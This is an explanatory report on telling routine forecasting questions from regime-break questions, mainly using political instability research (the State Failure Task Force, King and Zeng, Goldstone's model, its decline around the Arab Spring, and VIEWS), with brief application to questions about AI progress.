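# Telling routine questions from regime-break questions in AI forecasting

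## What is the difference between a routine question and a regime-break question?

Most forecasting extends past data. Demographers project a population from past births and deaths, and insurers price car policies from past drivers' accidents. This method fails when past patterns are about to break, as when a government that has lasted thirty years collapses in a month. Researchers who study political instability have worked on that problem since the 1990s, and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) progress now face a version of it.

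Political scientists distinguish continuation, in which an event already under way persists, from onset, in which an event starts in a place that was calm. For example, if a country is in a civil war, whether the war will still be going on twelve months later is a question about continuation, but in a year when the same country is calm, whether it will fall into war is a question about onset.

The second question is much harder. Mueller and Rauh (2021) explain in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* that countries get stuck in repeated cycles of violence, so past conflict predicts further conflict very well. When a war is already under way, a forecaster can extend that history.

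A country that has been calm for years has no such history, and its risk of conflict in any given month is tiny. Mueller and Rauh call outbreaks in such places the hard problem of conflict prediction. They quote Bazzi and colleagues (2019), whose models predicted new outbreaks poorly despite unusually rich data on two countries.

A routine question is one that a forecaster can answer well by extending a past record or applying a base rate. A typical example is whether a current situation will continue. The answer to a regime-break question depends on a sharp departure from the past, or on a change in the causes that produced the past record. A typical example is whether war will break out in a calm country. "Regime" is used here in its statistical sense, a stretch of time over which one pattern holds, while in political science it usually means a system of government. A coup in a country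 that has one every few years is therefore not a regime break, even though it topples a government. A pattern can also break without any change of government.

### Forecasting from the record

The simplest way to use a record of past events is to calculate a base rate, which is how often an event has happened among comparable cases, called the reference class. Mueller and Rauh counted any battle death after a month of peace as an outbreak, and found 2,112 outbreaks in about 56,000 country-months, a base rate of 3.8% a month. But hardly any country has a monthly risk of 3.8%. The chance of a relapse is close to 40% a month just after fighting stops, about 0.5% after more than two years of peace, and about 0.2% after more than ten. Almost 90% of all outbreaks come within two years of the previous fighting, a pattern that researchers call the conflict trap.

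The choice of reference class can change a base rate a lot even when the facts stay the same. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that experts and others made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The questions covered only plausible candidates, 21 in each round, and five of the 42 came out "yes" over 25 years, a rate of 12%. If both rounds had included all of the roughly 200 states in the world, the same five cases would give a rate of a little over 1%. Both rates are correct, but the lower one is of little use for judging the risk from Iran, because it mostly reflects countries like Iceland and Fiji.

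Two equally simple methods can forecast a quantity rather than a yes-or-no event. A no-change forecast keeps the quantity at its current value, and trend extrapolation continues its past rate of change. If a conflict killed 100 people last year and 120 this year, the no-change forecast for next year is 120. Trend extrapolation gives 140 if deaths keep rising by 20 a year, or 144 if they keep rising by 20% a year.

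These methods are surprisingly hard to beat. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) reports that in most models of conflict severity, the conflict's own history provides up to 90% of the explanatory power. Scoring rules add to the advantage. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which tests a model that forecasts deaths from past patterns of violence alone, reports that predicting zero is still the best way to keep the error down in zones without recent fighting. A general model tuned to minimise error will rarely predict an onset, because the reward for catching one is too small compared with the penalty for a false alarm, so a model can have a good average score without ever having predicted a war. *From Newswire to Nexus* also notes that a measure designed to give credit for forecasting change favoured no-change models even more strongly than the ordinary measures do.

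### Grading a forecast

One remedy is to grade a forecaster in several ways. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred events and about ten occur, she is well calibrated at 10%. Calibration is valuable but easy to achieve. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, someone who assigns the base rate to every case can be well calibrated while showing no skill in telling one case from another.

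AUROC measures that skill. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case that had the event above a randomly chosen case that did not. If two out of seven countries go to war, there are ten pairs of one warring and one peaceful country. A model that gave the warring country the higher risk in nine of those pairs has an AUROC of 0.9. A perfect ranking gets 1, while guessing or giving every country the same base rate gets 0.5.

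Precision is the share of alarms that are followed by the event, and it is often low when events are rare. Take 1,000 country-months that each follow ten years of calm. If the chance of an outbreak in each month is 0.2%, we would expect two outbreaks. Suppose a model flags both and wrongly flags only 2% of the quiet months, or about 20 of them. Two of its 22 alarms are right, a precision of 9%. Its AUROC would be about 0.98 or better, but precision matters more to anyone who has to act on the alarms.

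The remaining safeguard is the out-of-sample test, which evaluates a model on data not used to build it. With records for 1989 to 2020, for instance, a researcher might build a model on the first sixteen years and test it on the other sixteen. Mueller and Rauh went further by repeating the test every month. They built a model on data up to January 2005, forecast February, rebuilt the model with February's data to forecast March, and continued this way to August 2020. Each forecast used only data a policymaker could have had at the time.

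Mueller and Rauh's results show that a high overall score can hide poor performance on hard cases. A model with three inputs (the time since the last month with any battle deaths, with at least 50, and with at least 500) scored an AUROC of 0.92 across all cases. For countries that had been calm for ten years, the same forecasts scored 0.53, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Adding information from more than four million newspaper articles raised the score in those hard cases to 0.79.

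### Two meanings of a break

Writers on forecasting use "break" for two things, either of which can happen without the other. One is a break in events, where the outcome departs sharply from the recent past, as when a peaceful country goes to war. The other is a break in causes, where the relationship between warning signs and outcomes changes, so a model that used to predict such events stops working.

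Mueller and Rauh's hard cases are breaks in events with the causes more or less intact. Each outbreak came after at least a decade without a battle death, so for the country concerned it was a drastic change. Yet the signs in the newspapers, such as more coverage of terrorism and less of trade, went on preceding outbreaks in years that had played no part in building the model. (Monthly rebuilding would have absorbed some slow drift in the signs, so the test does not show that they were perfectly constant.)

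For the opposite case, suppose that two countries in every hundred fall into war each year, and that for decades they are nearly always among the poorest. Then the pattern shifts to mostly middle-income countries with disputed elections, while the number of wars stays the same. A forecaster who relies on the overall base rate won't notice the change, and one whose model relies on poverty will give the highest probabilities to the wrong countries. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, retested a once highly accurate model of political instability, found that it performed relatively poorly in more recent years, and concluded that the drivers of instability change over time.

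How much a break in causes hurts depends on what exactly changes. Economists use the term structural break for a lasting change in the level, the slope or the causes of a series, after which a model fitted to earlier data goes wrong. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, set out the algebra, and a toy version is enough to see the point. Let an outcome y depend on a single cause z by the rule

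y = 10 + 2(z − 3),

where z averages 3, and leave chance variation aside. If the 10 becomes 13, every forecast from the old rule will be 3 too low, and will go on being 3 too low until the forecaster revises the rule. This is a location shift, a change in the average level of the outcome. If instead the 2 becomes 4, the old rule is 2 too low when z is 4 and 2 too high when z is 2. The errors grow but they cancel, and the forecasts stay right on average.

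In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) note that changes of slope like that can be hard to detect and may have no noticeable effect on forecast accuracy, though they can seriously distort policy. In the toy example, a government that raised z in order to raise y would get twice the effect it expected.

The same paper argues that whether a structural break occurs depends as much on the model as on the world. If a series follows one rule until some date and another rule afterwards, a model with a single fixed rule breaks down on that date, while a model that contains both rules and switches between them at the right moment keeps working. Forecasters seldom know about the switch beforehand. Still, whether a question is routine or regime-break depends partly on the records the forecaster has. For example, the war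 that could not be foreseen from battle deaths was partly foreseeable from newspapers.

### A scale, and what the horizon does

Routine and regime-break questions are thus the ends of a scale. Among onsets, renewed war in a country that stopped fighting last month is close to a routine question, while war after ten years of peace is close to a regime-break question. The model that uses only conflict history becomes less accurate as the calm lengthens, and for outbreaks more than about thirty months after the last fighting, Mueller and Rauh's newspaper data alone predict better than that model.

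Where a question falls on the scale also depends on its wording. According to *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), current systems are much better at finding the places at risk than at predicting when violence will erupt. Tetlock and colleagues compare this kind of knowledge to that of a structural engineer, who can estimate how the risk of a house sliding down a hill grows over the years but can't name the day it will slide. "Which of these countries are most likely to see a war in the next ten years?" is a more routine question than "Will there be a war in this one by June?"

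A longer horizon usually pushes a question towards the regime-break end. Part of the reason is arithmetic. The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened yet. If it is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one event in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

If an event has a hazard rate of 1% a year, a forecast of "no change" for the coming year has a 99% chance of being right. The chance of the event rises to 22% over 25 years and 63.4% over a century, so a no-change forecast for the century is more likely wrong than right. Tetlock and colleagues calculate the century figure for nuclear war, purely as an illustration. The calculation assumes that the rate stays at 1% for a hundred years, but the causes have more time to change with every added decade.

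Tetlock and colleagues scored long-range forecasts of nuclear proliferation and of changes to national borders. Errors grew with the horizon for both, but about two and a half times as fast for borders. So two questions with the same ten-year horizon can fall at different points on the scale from routine to regime-break.

AI forecasting includes questions near both the routine and regime-break ends, and the time until a question resolves also limits what anyone can check. A forecaster's calibration can be measured only after many of her questions have resolved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that forecasters therefore cannot be calibrated directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It proposes tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away instead.

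A question near the routine end is how long the time horizon of the best AI systems will be six months from now. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a set success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. A question near the regime-break end is whether AI systems will take over AI research within a few years and speed up progress to several times its fastest rate so far.

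## How did the State Failure Task Force forecast revolutions and wars, and how accurate was it?

In 1994 Vice President Al Gore asked for a study of why states collapse, and that October the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up the State Failure Task Force. The cold war had ended, Somalia's central government had disintegrated, and American officials wanted warning of the next such crisis. The group's brief, quoted in Marshall and Cole's *The Problem of "State Failure" and the Complex Societal-Systems Approach*, was to find the factors and critical thresholds that signal a high risk of crisis about two years ahead. Academics led the work. The CIA paid for it, but the researchers used only open sources, not intelligence reports.

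Because the brief asked for warning, the task force studied onset and left continuation aside.

### What counted as a failure

The group first defined state failure as a collapse of central authority lasting several years. Marshall and Cole report that it found fewer than twenty such cases since 1955, too few for statistical analysis. It therefore widened the definition to include four kinds of crisis: revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, genocides and politicides (campaigns to destroy a political group rather than an ethnic one), and adverse regime changes. An adverse regime change, in the political sense of "regime", is typically a sharp move from democracy towards autocracy, such as a coup against an elected government, but the collapse of a state also counts.

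A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticizes the broad category of "failed states", arguing that analysts invented it first and looked for data afterwards. The criticism is partly fair, because a bloodless coup and a genocide call for very different responses, but whether they share warning signs is an empirical question. The task force expected to need a separate model for each kind of crisis and eventually found that one model was enough.

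*State Failure Task Force Report: Phase II Findings* (Esty, Goldstone, Gurr and colleagues, 1998) compared 113 crises with 339 randomly chosen cases in which a country stayed calm, using data on each troubled country from two years before its crisis began. The researchers started with about 600 variables, picked 75 that looked relevant and had decent data, and narrowed these to the 31 that best distinguished the crises from the calm cases. The best model used only three: infant mortality, openness to trade (imports plus exports as a share of GDP) and the level of democracy. It classified about two-thirds of the cases correctly.

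The task force used the infant death rate as a measure of general living conditions, not because it thought infant deaths cause revolutions. In some versions of the model, income per head worked almost as well.

A second round extended the list to 127 crises and separated full democracies from partial ones. A partial democracy holds elections but keeps some autocratic features, such as a president with hardly any checks on his power or an intimidated judiciary. Other things being equal, partial democracies were three times as likely to fail as other countries. Infant mortality above the world median also tripled the risk, and below-average trade doubled it. In sub-Saharan Africa, partial democracies were eleven times as likely to fail as autocracies.

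The model's two-thirds accuracy is easy to misread. A forecaster who called all 452 cases calm would have been right about 339 of them, or 75%, but would have missed every crisis. The model correctly identified about two-thirds of the crises and two-thirds of the calm cases. However, crises made up a quarter of the sample only because the researchers had built it that way. The actual share is closer to one country-year in fifty, and two political scientists outside the group showed how much that difference mattered.

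### The sampling error

King and Zeng (2001) published the first independent evaluation of the task force's work in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*. They concluded that its reported probabilities were too large, that it had exaggerated its forecasting performance, and that errors in its methods had biased its findings about causes in unpredictable directions.

The task force borrowed its design from medicine. Researchers who study a rare disease often compare every patient they can find with a sample of healthy people, because collecting data on the whole population would waste effort. The design is sound, but the probabilities it produces apply to the sample, and researchers have to convert them to get probabilities for the whole population.

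The conversion is easiest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 0.72 is odds of 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6. The task force's main method was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into odds. In such a model, oversampling the failures inflates every country's odds by the same factor, so that

true odds = model's odds × [τ/(1 − τ)] × [(1 − s)/s],

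where τ is the share of failures in the world and s their share in the sample. With s at a quarter and τ a little over 1.5%, which is roughly what the corrected figures imply, the true odds are the model's odds divided by about 21.

King (2005), in *State Failure*, gives two examples. The task force reported a 0.72 probability that Brazil would fail, and the corrected figure was 0.11. For Somalia, the reported probability was 0.45 and the corrected one was 0.04. Dividing the reported odds by 21 gives both corrected figures.

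Dividing every country's odds by 21 does not change the order of the countries, so the error did not affect the model's ability to tell riskier countries from safer ones. It did ruin the model's calibration by making the probabilities much too high. An official who read 0.72 would have expected state failure in Brazil, whereas 0.11 means it probably won't happen, even though the risk is several times the average.

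The same error hid how heavily the task force was weighting missed failures against false alarms. It predicted failure whenever the model's figure passed 0.26, which King and Zeng calculate corresponds to a true probability of about 0.016. Predicting failure at that probability makes sense only if a missed failure is about 60 times as bad as a false alarm, because (1 − 0.016)/0.016 is roughly 60. King and Zeng suspect that the group may have meant to set the ratio at three. They don't claim that 60 is wrong, and say it might even be too small for people living in the countries at risk, but a ratio like that should be chosen deliberately.

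They also praised the task force's data as the best and most carefully collected on the subject, and used them to build a model that beat the corrected version of the task force's model, however heavily misses were weighted against false alarms. Correcting for the sampling improved on the original analysis more than any other change they made, including the use of neural networks (flexible models that can pick up complicated interactions between inputs).

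The government required the task force to leave the United States out of every analysis. King was writing just after Hurricane Katrina, when a third of the New Orleans police had not turned up for work, and he thought the city met the task force's definition of a failed state.

### The 2010 model

The group became the Political Instability Task Force in 2003. Marshall and Cole explain that "failure" sounded pejorative and that foreign policy was mainly concerned with lesser forms of instability. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) presented the task force's best-known model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. They reported that it distinguished countries heading for instability from those that would stay calm, two years ahead and with over 80% accuracy.

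The task force started from a list of every episode of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries of more than half a million people. A civil war counted only if it killed at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. Most of the adverse regime changes on the list were falls of six or more points within three years on the Polity scale, a 21-point measure that runs from autocracy to democracy. Peaceful moves to democracy, like Spain's after Franco, did not count as instability.

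Events less than five years apart in the same country counted as one episode. This rule sounds like bookkeeping, but it makes the forecasting problem harder. Fighting that resumes after a short lull, the easiest kind to predict, belongs to the old episode. The onsets that remain are mostly fresh ones, well towards the regime-break end of the scale. (Goldstone and colleagues looked for signs that earlier instability raised the risk of new episodes and found none, which fits.)

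The list contained 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years, a rate of 1.9%. About half combined several kinds of crisis, and most of the others were adverse regime changes alone. The researchers excluded 24 episodes, mainly in newly independent countries, for lack of reliable data from two years before the onset, which left 117.

Next the researchers matched each onset with three calm countries from the same region and year. If a country in sub-Saharan Africa became unstable in 1969, for example, they randomly picked three others in the region that had stayed calm from at least 1965 to 1971, and compared all four as they had been in 1967. Matching keeps a model from scoring well merely by predicting more crises in Africa than in Western Europe. The researchers drew the calm countries three separate times, and the results hardly changed.

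They tried many variables and kept four: the type of government (in five categories), infant mortality relative to the world average, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and state-led discrimination against a minority. The four do not include openness to trade, which was one of the three inputs in the 1990s. The table gives the effect of each input on the odds of an onset two years later, with the other inputs held fixed.

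| Input | Comparison | Odds multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of government | Partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | 36.9 | 13.5 to 101 |
| | Partial autocracy, against full autocracy | 6.4 | 2.5 to 16 |
| | Partial democracy without factionalism, against full autocracy | 6.2 | 2.2 to 18 |
| | Full democracy, against full autocracy | 2.7 | 0.7 to 10 |
| Infant mortality | Country at the 75th percentile, against the 25th | 6.6 | 2.9 to 15 |
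| Conflict in neighbouring states | Four or more, against fewer | 22.0 | 3.4 to 142 |
| State-led discrimination | Present, against absent | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.5 |

The ranges are wide because there were only 117 onsets, and only 11 of those were in countries with four or more neighbours in conflict. Still, the effect of factionalism, meaning a winner-take-all fight between polarised political blocs, stands out. The examples given are Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup. If a full autocracy had a 0.2% risk of instability, an otherwise similar partial democracy with factionalism would have a risk of about 7%.

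The political scientist James Vreeland had objected that using this category to forecast violence is partly circular, because the people who code countries as factional take low-level political violence into account. Goldstone and colleagues replied by adding separate measures of unrest and protest to the model. If factionalism were only a stand-in for unrest, its effect should have shrunk, but it did not change significantly.

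Finally, the researchers ranked the cases by the model's score and set the cut-off where the error rate was about the same for onsets and calm cases. The model correctly classified 80.3% of the onsets and 81.8% of the calm cases. On nearly the same cases, a model using the variables from James Fearon and David Laitin's leading model of civil war, such as income, population and mountainous terrain, correctly classified about 71% of each. Goldstone and colleagues found no substantial improvement from neural networks, although King and Zeng had found them helpful.

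### The test on 1995–2004

All of those figures come from the matched samples, so Goldstone and colleagues also tested the model on the whole world to see how well an analyst using it in 1994 would have done. Using data up to that year, they set the weights on the inputs and ranked countries by their risk of instability in 1995, based on each country's inputs from 1993. They then added the 1995 data, reset the weights, ranked countries for 1996, and repeated this for each year through 2004. They left out countries already in crisis and those less than two years old.

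That produced 1,246 country-years and 21 onsets. If the analyst had raised an alarm for the top fifth of the ranking each year, the decade would have looked like this:

| | Onset | Stayed calm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth by risk | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Other four-fifths | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| All | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model flagged 18 of the 21 onsets (86%) and correctly left 81% of the calm country-years unflagged. Of the 251 country-years it flagged, 18 had an onset, a precision of 7.2%. The base rate was 21 out of 1,246, or 1.7%, so a flag from the model was a little over four times as likely to be right as one assigned at random. Among the country-years it did not flag, 0.3% had an onset.

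The analyst would have listed about 25 countries every year, and on average about two of them would have had an onset in the year of the forecast. Whether that is good enough to act on depends on how much acting would require. "Over 80% accuracy" is a poor guide, since predicting calm for every country every year would have been right 98.3% of the time.

The ranking itself was very good. Fourteen of the onsets were in the top tenth and four in the second tenth. Of the three misses, one was in the second fifth and two were in the third. Those positions imply an AUROC of roughly 0.88. The model also classified about 85% correctly when Goldstone and colleagues ran it on matched cases from sub-Saharan Africa alone, so its accuracy did not come only from the easy task of ranking rich democracies as low-risk.

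A more serious doubt is that this may not have been an out-of-sample test. The weights for each forecast used only earlier data, but the task force had chosen the inputs by trying a great many variables on records that ran to 2003 and keeping the four that worked best. An analyst in 1994 could not have known which four to pick. The model the task force had in 1995 used three inputs and classified two-thirds of its cases correctly.

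The fairest evidence is four onsets that the researchers added to their list only after building the model: Guinea in 2000, and Iran, Thailand and Yemen in 2004. The model had placed three of the four in the top fifth of its risk ranking. A random ranking would do that well about 3% of the time, so the result is encouraging, but four cases are too few to settle much. Bowlsby and colleagues retested the model and found that it was less accurate in later years.

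### Why "87%" does not describe the world

In the worldwide test, the model's highest tenth held about 125 country-years and 14 onsets, a rate of 11%. Goldstone and colleagues also report that 87% of the country-years in the highest tenth went on to an onset two years later, which could mislead a quick reader into thinking that nearly nine out of ten countries at the top of the list collapse.

The 87% figure comes from the matched samples, which were built so that one case in four was an onset. Each sample had 468 cases, so its top tenth held about 47, of which about 41 were onsets and six were calm. The sample included every usable onset but only a small fraction of the calm country-years, so each calm case represents roughly twenty actual ones. With that weighting, the six false alarms become about 120, and the share of onsets falls from 87% to about a quarter.

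It drops further, to 11%, mainly because the two top tenths are different groups. The top tenth of a sample with a high share of crises represents perhaps the riskiest one in fifty of the world's countries, a much smaller group with a higher average risk than the top tenth of all countries.

This is the same point King and Zeng made. Goldstone and colleagues knew it and adjusted their probabilities for the sampling before ranking the countries. But the 87% is still a count of cases in the sample, however the model's probabilities are adjusted.

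### A ranking without dates

Such a model ranks countries by risk. It does not give a date for a crisis or identify the event that will trigger one.

The model's accuracy depended little on the age of its data, which suggests that it detects lasting weaknesses rather than the approach of a crisis. It classified just over 80% of the matched cases correctly with data from two years before the onset, slightly more with data from one year before, and still 75% with data from four years before. If it were detecting an approaching crisis, its accuracy should climb steeply as the onset drew near.

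In the worldwide test, countries in the top tenth had an onset rate of about 11.2% a year. If that rate never varied, 45% of them would have an onset within five years (1 − (1 − 0.112)⁵) and 70% within ten. Goldstone and colleagues followed countries from the time they first entered the highest-risk tenth and estimated that almost half had an onset within five years and nearly 70% within ten. The match may be partly luck, since the two calculations use different data. Still, knowing that a country has entered the top tenth helps a forecaster a lot in predicting whether it will have an onset in the next decade, but very little in predicting the year.

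Esty and colleagues conceded early on that the task force's general models were "less useful in forecasting outcomes for individual countries", and ran a pilot study to see whether daily news could supply the timing the models lacked. They took twelve cases from sub-Saharan Africa: four ethnic wars, four crises of government and four countries that stayed calm. For each case, they went through two years of Reuters reports and recorded "accelerators", such as attacks on the symbols of an ethnic group or foreign support for its cause. They also recorded calming events, such as negotiations, and triggers that pushed a crisis into its next phase.

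In Zaire, accelerators built up from April 1990 to a peak in October 1991, and ran high again in the first three months of 1992. Ethnic war began that April. The buildup looks like a clear warning only in hindsight. An observer who warned of war at the October peak would have been six months early, and could not have known that this peak, unlike others elsewhere, would end in war.

Twelve cases were too few for a proper statistical test, but the researchers found that countries in crisis were more like one another than like the calm countries in how events clustered over time. The daily record also led them to move the start dates of four crises, which seemed to have begun earlier or later than the task force had thought.

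## Why did the instability model stop working, and why did it miss the Arab Spring?

The task force's 2010 model placed 18 of the 21 instability onsets between 1995 and 2004 in the riskiest fifth of its yearly rankings. A random ranking would put 20% of onsets there. Bowlsby and colleagues repeated the test on 2005 to 2014, and the model's share fell from 85.7% to 35.3%. The onsets it missed included those in Egypt, Libya and Syria in 2011.

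The 35.3% share is six of 17 onsets, a sample small enough for luck to matter a lot. A random ranking would put six or more of the 17 in the top fifth about 11% of the time, so the later result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The decline is harder to attribute to luck, because a model that was equally good in both decades would show a fall this large about once in 500 tries.

That last figure overstates the case a little, because 1995–2004 was the model's best period. Bowlsby and colleagues calculated the AUROC over a moving ten-year window and found that accuracy varied substantially. It peaked in the decade that Goldstone and colleagues had used for the worldwide test in their 2010 paper.

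### Do the uprisings explain the decline?

The Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010, is an easy explanation for the model's failure. The model's strongest predictor was the type of government, and it rated full autocracies the least risky of the five types. A partial democracy with factionalism had about 37 times a full autocracy's odds of an onset of instability. A series of revolts against entrenched autocrats was therefore close to the worst case for the model.

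Bowlsby and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the Arab cases, and the decline remained. Without the three misses in Egypt, Libya and Syria, the model would have caught six of 14 onsets, or 43%, which is still only half its earlier rate.

They also found that none of the model's core variables was statistically significant in 2005–2014. With so few onsets, most of them would have failed the test even if they still mattered. Goldstone and colleagues got wide ranges for their estimates with 117 onsets, and with 17 the ranges would be roughly 2.6 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. If state-led discrimination had kept its old effect of multiplying the odds by 1.9, the range would run from about 0.4 to 9, which includes no effect. The ranges for infant mortality and conflict in neighbouring states would include no effect too.

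The old effect of factionalism, by contrast, was so large that even with 17 onsets the range would start at about 2.6, well above no effect. So the result for factionalism is evidence that something had changed, or that the original estimate had been much too high. The 2.6 is a rough calculation that assumes the two samples are otherwise alike.

### Changed causes, a flawed model or a lucky decade

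Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the drivers of instability change over time, which this report calls a break in causes. The model may also have been wrong from the start because it had fitted chance patterns in the older data. A third possibility is that the decade used for the test happened to make the model look more accurate than it was. All three explanations could be true, and the evidence gives some support to each.

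*Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, by Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), gives some support to the idea that the causes changed. Its model is a simpler successor built from the same task force's list of crises, with three inputs: the type of government, infant mortality and the number of years since the last crisis. The model gave Ivory Coast, an autocracy in 2000, a 10% chance of instability within two years. The figure would have been 5% if the country had been a partial democracy without factionalism. In the 2010 model, partial democracies without factionalism had about six times the odds of autocracies. The newer model therefore reverses the order, as the Arab Spring would suggest, but this is only a hint because the ranges around its two figures overlap and the models have different inputs. Factionalism was still the most dangerous condition,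 at 31%.

The same study also suggests that older models were overfitted, meaning they were tuned to quirks of past data. Baillie and colleagues added inputs one at a time and found that accuracy stopped improving after three. They also tried an automatic method of choosing inputs, which picked 11 on average and a different set on each run. For forecasts one year ahead in 2000–2015, the automatic method's score was half that of the three-input model.

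Data problems can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Mueller and Rauh point out that researchers often revise country statistics years later, so a test on the past may use information that nobody had at the time. They also note that many standard inputs arrive several years late. According to Baillie and colleagues, one of the 2010 model's four inputs, state-led discrimination, has not been updated since 2009, so nobody can use the original model to make new forecasts.

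The task force had already seen most of the years in the model's best decade when it chose the inputs, so the peak was to be expected and probably wasn't luck.

To check whether the problem was limited to one model, Bowlsby and colleagues repeated Chenoweth and Ulfelder's 2017 attempt to predict nonviolent uprisings and a 2013 study by Hegre and colleagues that modeled the onset and continuation of armed conflict. They found similar problems in both, though the models did not all decline together. A single worldwide change around 2005 should have hurt them all at about the same time, so the uneven pattern fits better with relationships that are always changing, or with models that suit some periods better than others.

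Bowlsby and colleagues also argue that researchers should be careful about treating a good forecast as evidence for a mechanism. The success of the 2010 model had seemed to support the view that factional politics brings governments down. But a variable can predict well for a decade because it is correlated with the real cause, then stop predicting well when that correlation ends.

If the causes of instability change over time, old data may mislead forecasters, but recent data alone contain too few crises. Baillie and colleagues tested records of different lengths and got the best results with 16 or 17 years of data, with no clear gain from going further back.

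Their own model held up moderately well. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision as an analyst lowers the alarm threshold until she has caught every onset. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores about the base rate, here 0.02 (2.0% a year). For forecasts one year ahead, the model scored 0.108 on the years used to build it and 0.078 on 2000–2015. Baillie and colleagues take this as a sign that the model will stay reliable, because the new score lies inside the expected range of 0.04 to 0.18. But the score could have fallen by more than half and still been inside that range. The model also tended to predict too many crises among the countries it ranked as riskiest, which Baillie and colleagues link to a long decline in instability since the late 1960s. That decline is a location shift of the kind Clements and Hendry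 describe.

### Why Tunisia does not count as a miss

The uprisings began in Tunisia, where protesters drove out President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali in January 2011. Tunisia is not on the list of failures above because the task force did not count moves towards democracy as instability. Tunisia's revolution led to competitive elections without a civil war or genocide, so under the task force's rules there was no crisis to predict.

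A model that gave Tunisia a low score in 2010 was therefore correct by its own definition, but useless to a diplomat who wanted to know whether Ben Ali would still be president in a year. The definition makes sense for an American government worried about collapsing states, but it means the task force's published accuracy covers only some of the ways a government can fall. Anyone who wants a forecast of revolutions has to check which ones the score includes.

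### What experts and risk indices expected

Gregory Gause argued in *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2011) that the uprisings also surprised most academic specialists on the region. These specialists knew that Arab governments were unpopular and had serious economic problems, but they had spent years explaining why the autocracies were so stable, and they underestimated the forces working against those governments.

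*Explaining the Arab Uprisings*, published on the political science site Good Authority, disputes the charge, arguing that popular mobilisation, civil society and new media had been a major part of the field all along. Both accounts can be right, because scholars had studied protest in depth but may not have expected it to topple a president. Neither side points to a dated forecast that came true.

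Risk ratings were too favourable as well. In an argument summarised by Democracy Digest, World Bank economist Elena Ianchovichina notes that most Arab states had been thought more stable than other developing countries. She calls the uprisings a black swan, a surprising event with huge consequences that seems explicable afterwards. In her account, autocratic governments had suppressed dissent, which hid the growing risks.

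The Fund for Peace, which publishes an index of failing states, had not put Tunisia among the countries most at risk either. It also uses software to track indicators of political pressure in millions of news reports. Looking back at those data for the organisation, Nate Haken (2013) found that North Africa's scores for human rights and for grievances between groups had been worsening for some time. The region's score for state legitimacy then deteriorated sharply in November 2010, a month before the Tunisian protests began.

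Despite this apparent warning, Haken does not claim that the index could have predicted the Arab Spring, and his data show why. Several of Tunisia's indicators had also jumped in October 2009, when Ben Ali won a fifth term in a flawed election, but no revolution followed for over a year. An analyst would have had to treat that jump as noise and the next as the start of a revolution. The observer of Zaire in 1991 faced a similar problem.

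### A forecast made before the uprisings

Few long-range forecasts of war are old enough to grade, but one dates from just before the Arab Spring. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*, the 2013 study that Bowlsby and colleagues re-tested, estimated each country's yearly probability of internal armed conflict from factors including poverty, education, population and conflict history. Fitted to data up to 2000 and tested on 2007–2009, its model scored an AUROC of 0.937. At a 30% probability threshold, it correctly predicted 79% of the conflicts and wrongly predicted conflict in 8.5% of the peaceful cases.

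*Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) compares the forecasts with events up to 2018. With the same 30% threshold, the model predicted nearly 70% of the wars and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the peaceful cases. With a 50% threshold, it predicted only 30% of the wars and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the peaceful cases. It was right that Sri Lanka's conflict would end and that Burkina Faso would have one in 2015, but it was wrong about Libya and Syria in 2011.

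Nygård and colleagues conclude that civil war can, in general, be predicted, and their results look far better than the instability model's. If 150 of every 1,000 country-years were years of war, the 30% threshold would correctly flag about 105 of them and raise about 30 false alarms, a precision of 78%. The instability model's precision in its best decade was 7.2%.

Most of the difference comes from what each group forecast. The researchers forecast whether a country would be at war in a given year, which includes wars already under way and those that resume after a pause. The task force counted only new crises. Nygård and colleagues acknowledge that their model is good at telling countries that have wars from those that never do, but weaker on exactly when a war will start. They add that it does worse on wars that follow political upheavals, which were not among its inputs.

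### VIEWS and the problem of peaceful countries

The best-known successor is the Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). It has published forecasts every month since July 2018, each covering the next 36 months. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report on the project's work in 2025, the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts, though for political reasons they rarely reveal how.

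*ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first version of VIEWS, which covered Africa, overestimated the chance that existing conflicts would continue, as in Sudan in 2017–18. The model also underestimated the risk in countries that had been peaceful. For example, it gave low probabilities of conflict in Eritrea, which had seen little violence before 2016.

To address this, they combined 16 models, some of them designed for the hard cases. Some models use facts about a country's institutions and economy that change slowly and matter more when forecasting two or three years ahead. Others use monthly signs of tension, such as protests, coups, drought and warnings from the International Crisis Group, which monitors conflicts. One model is trained only on onsets, defined as the first month in two years with at least 25 deaths.

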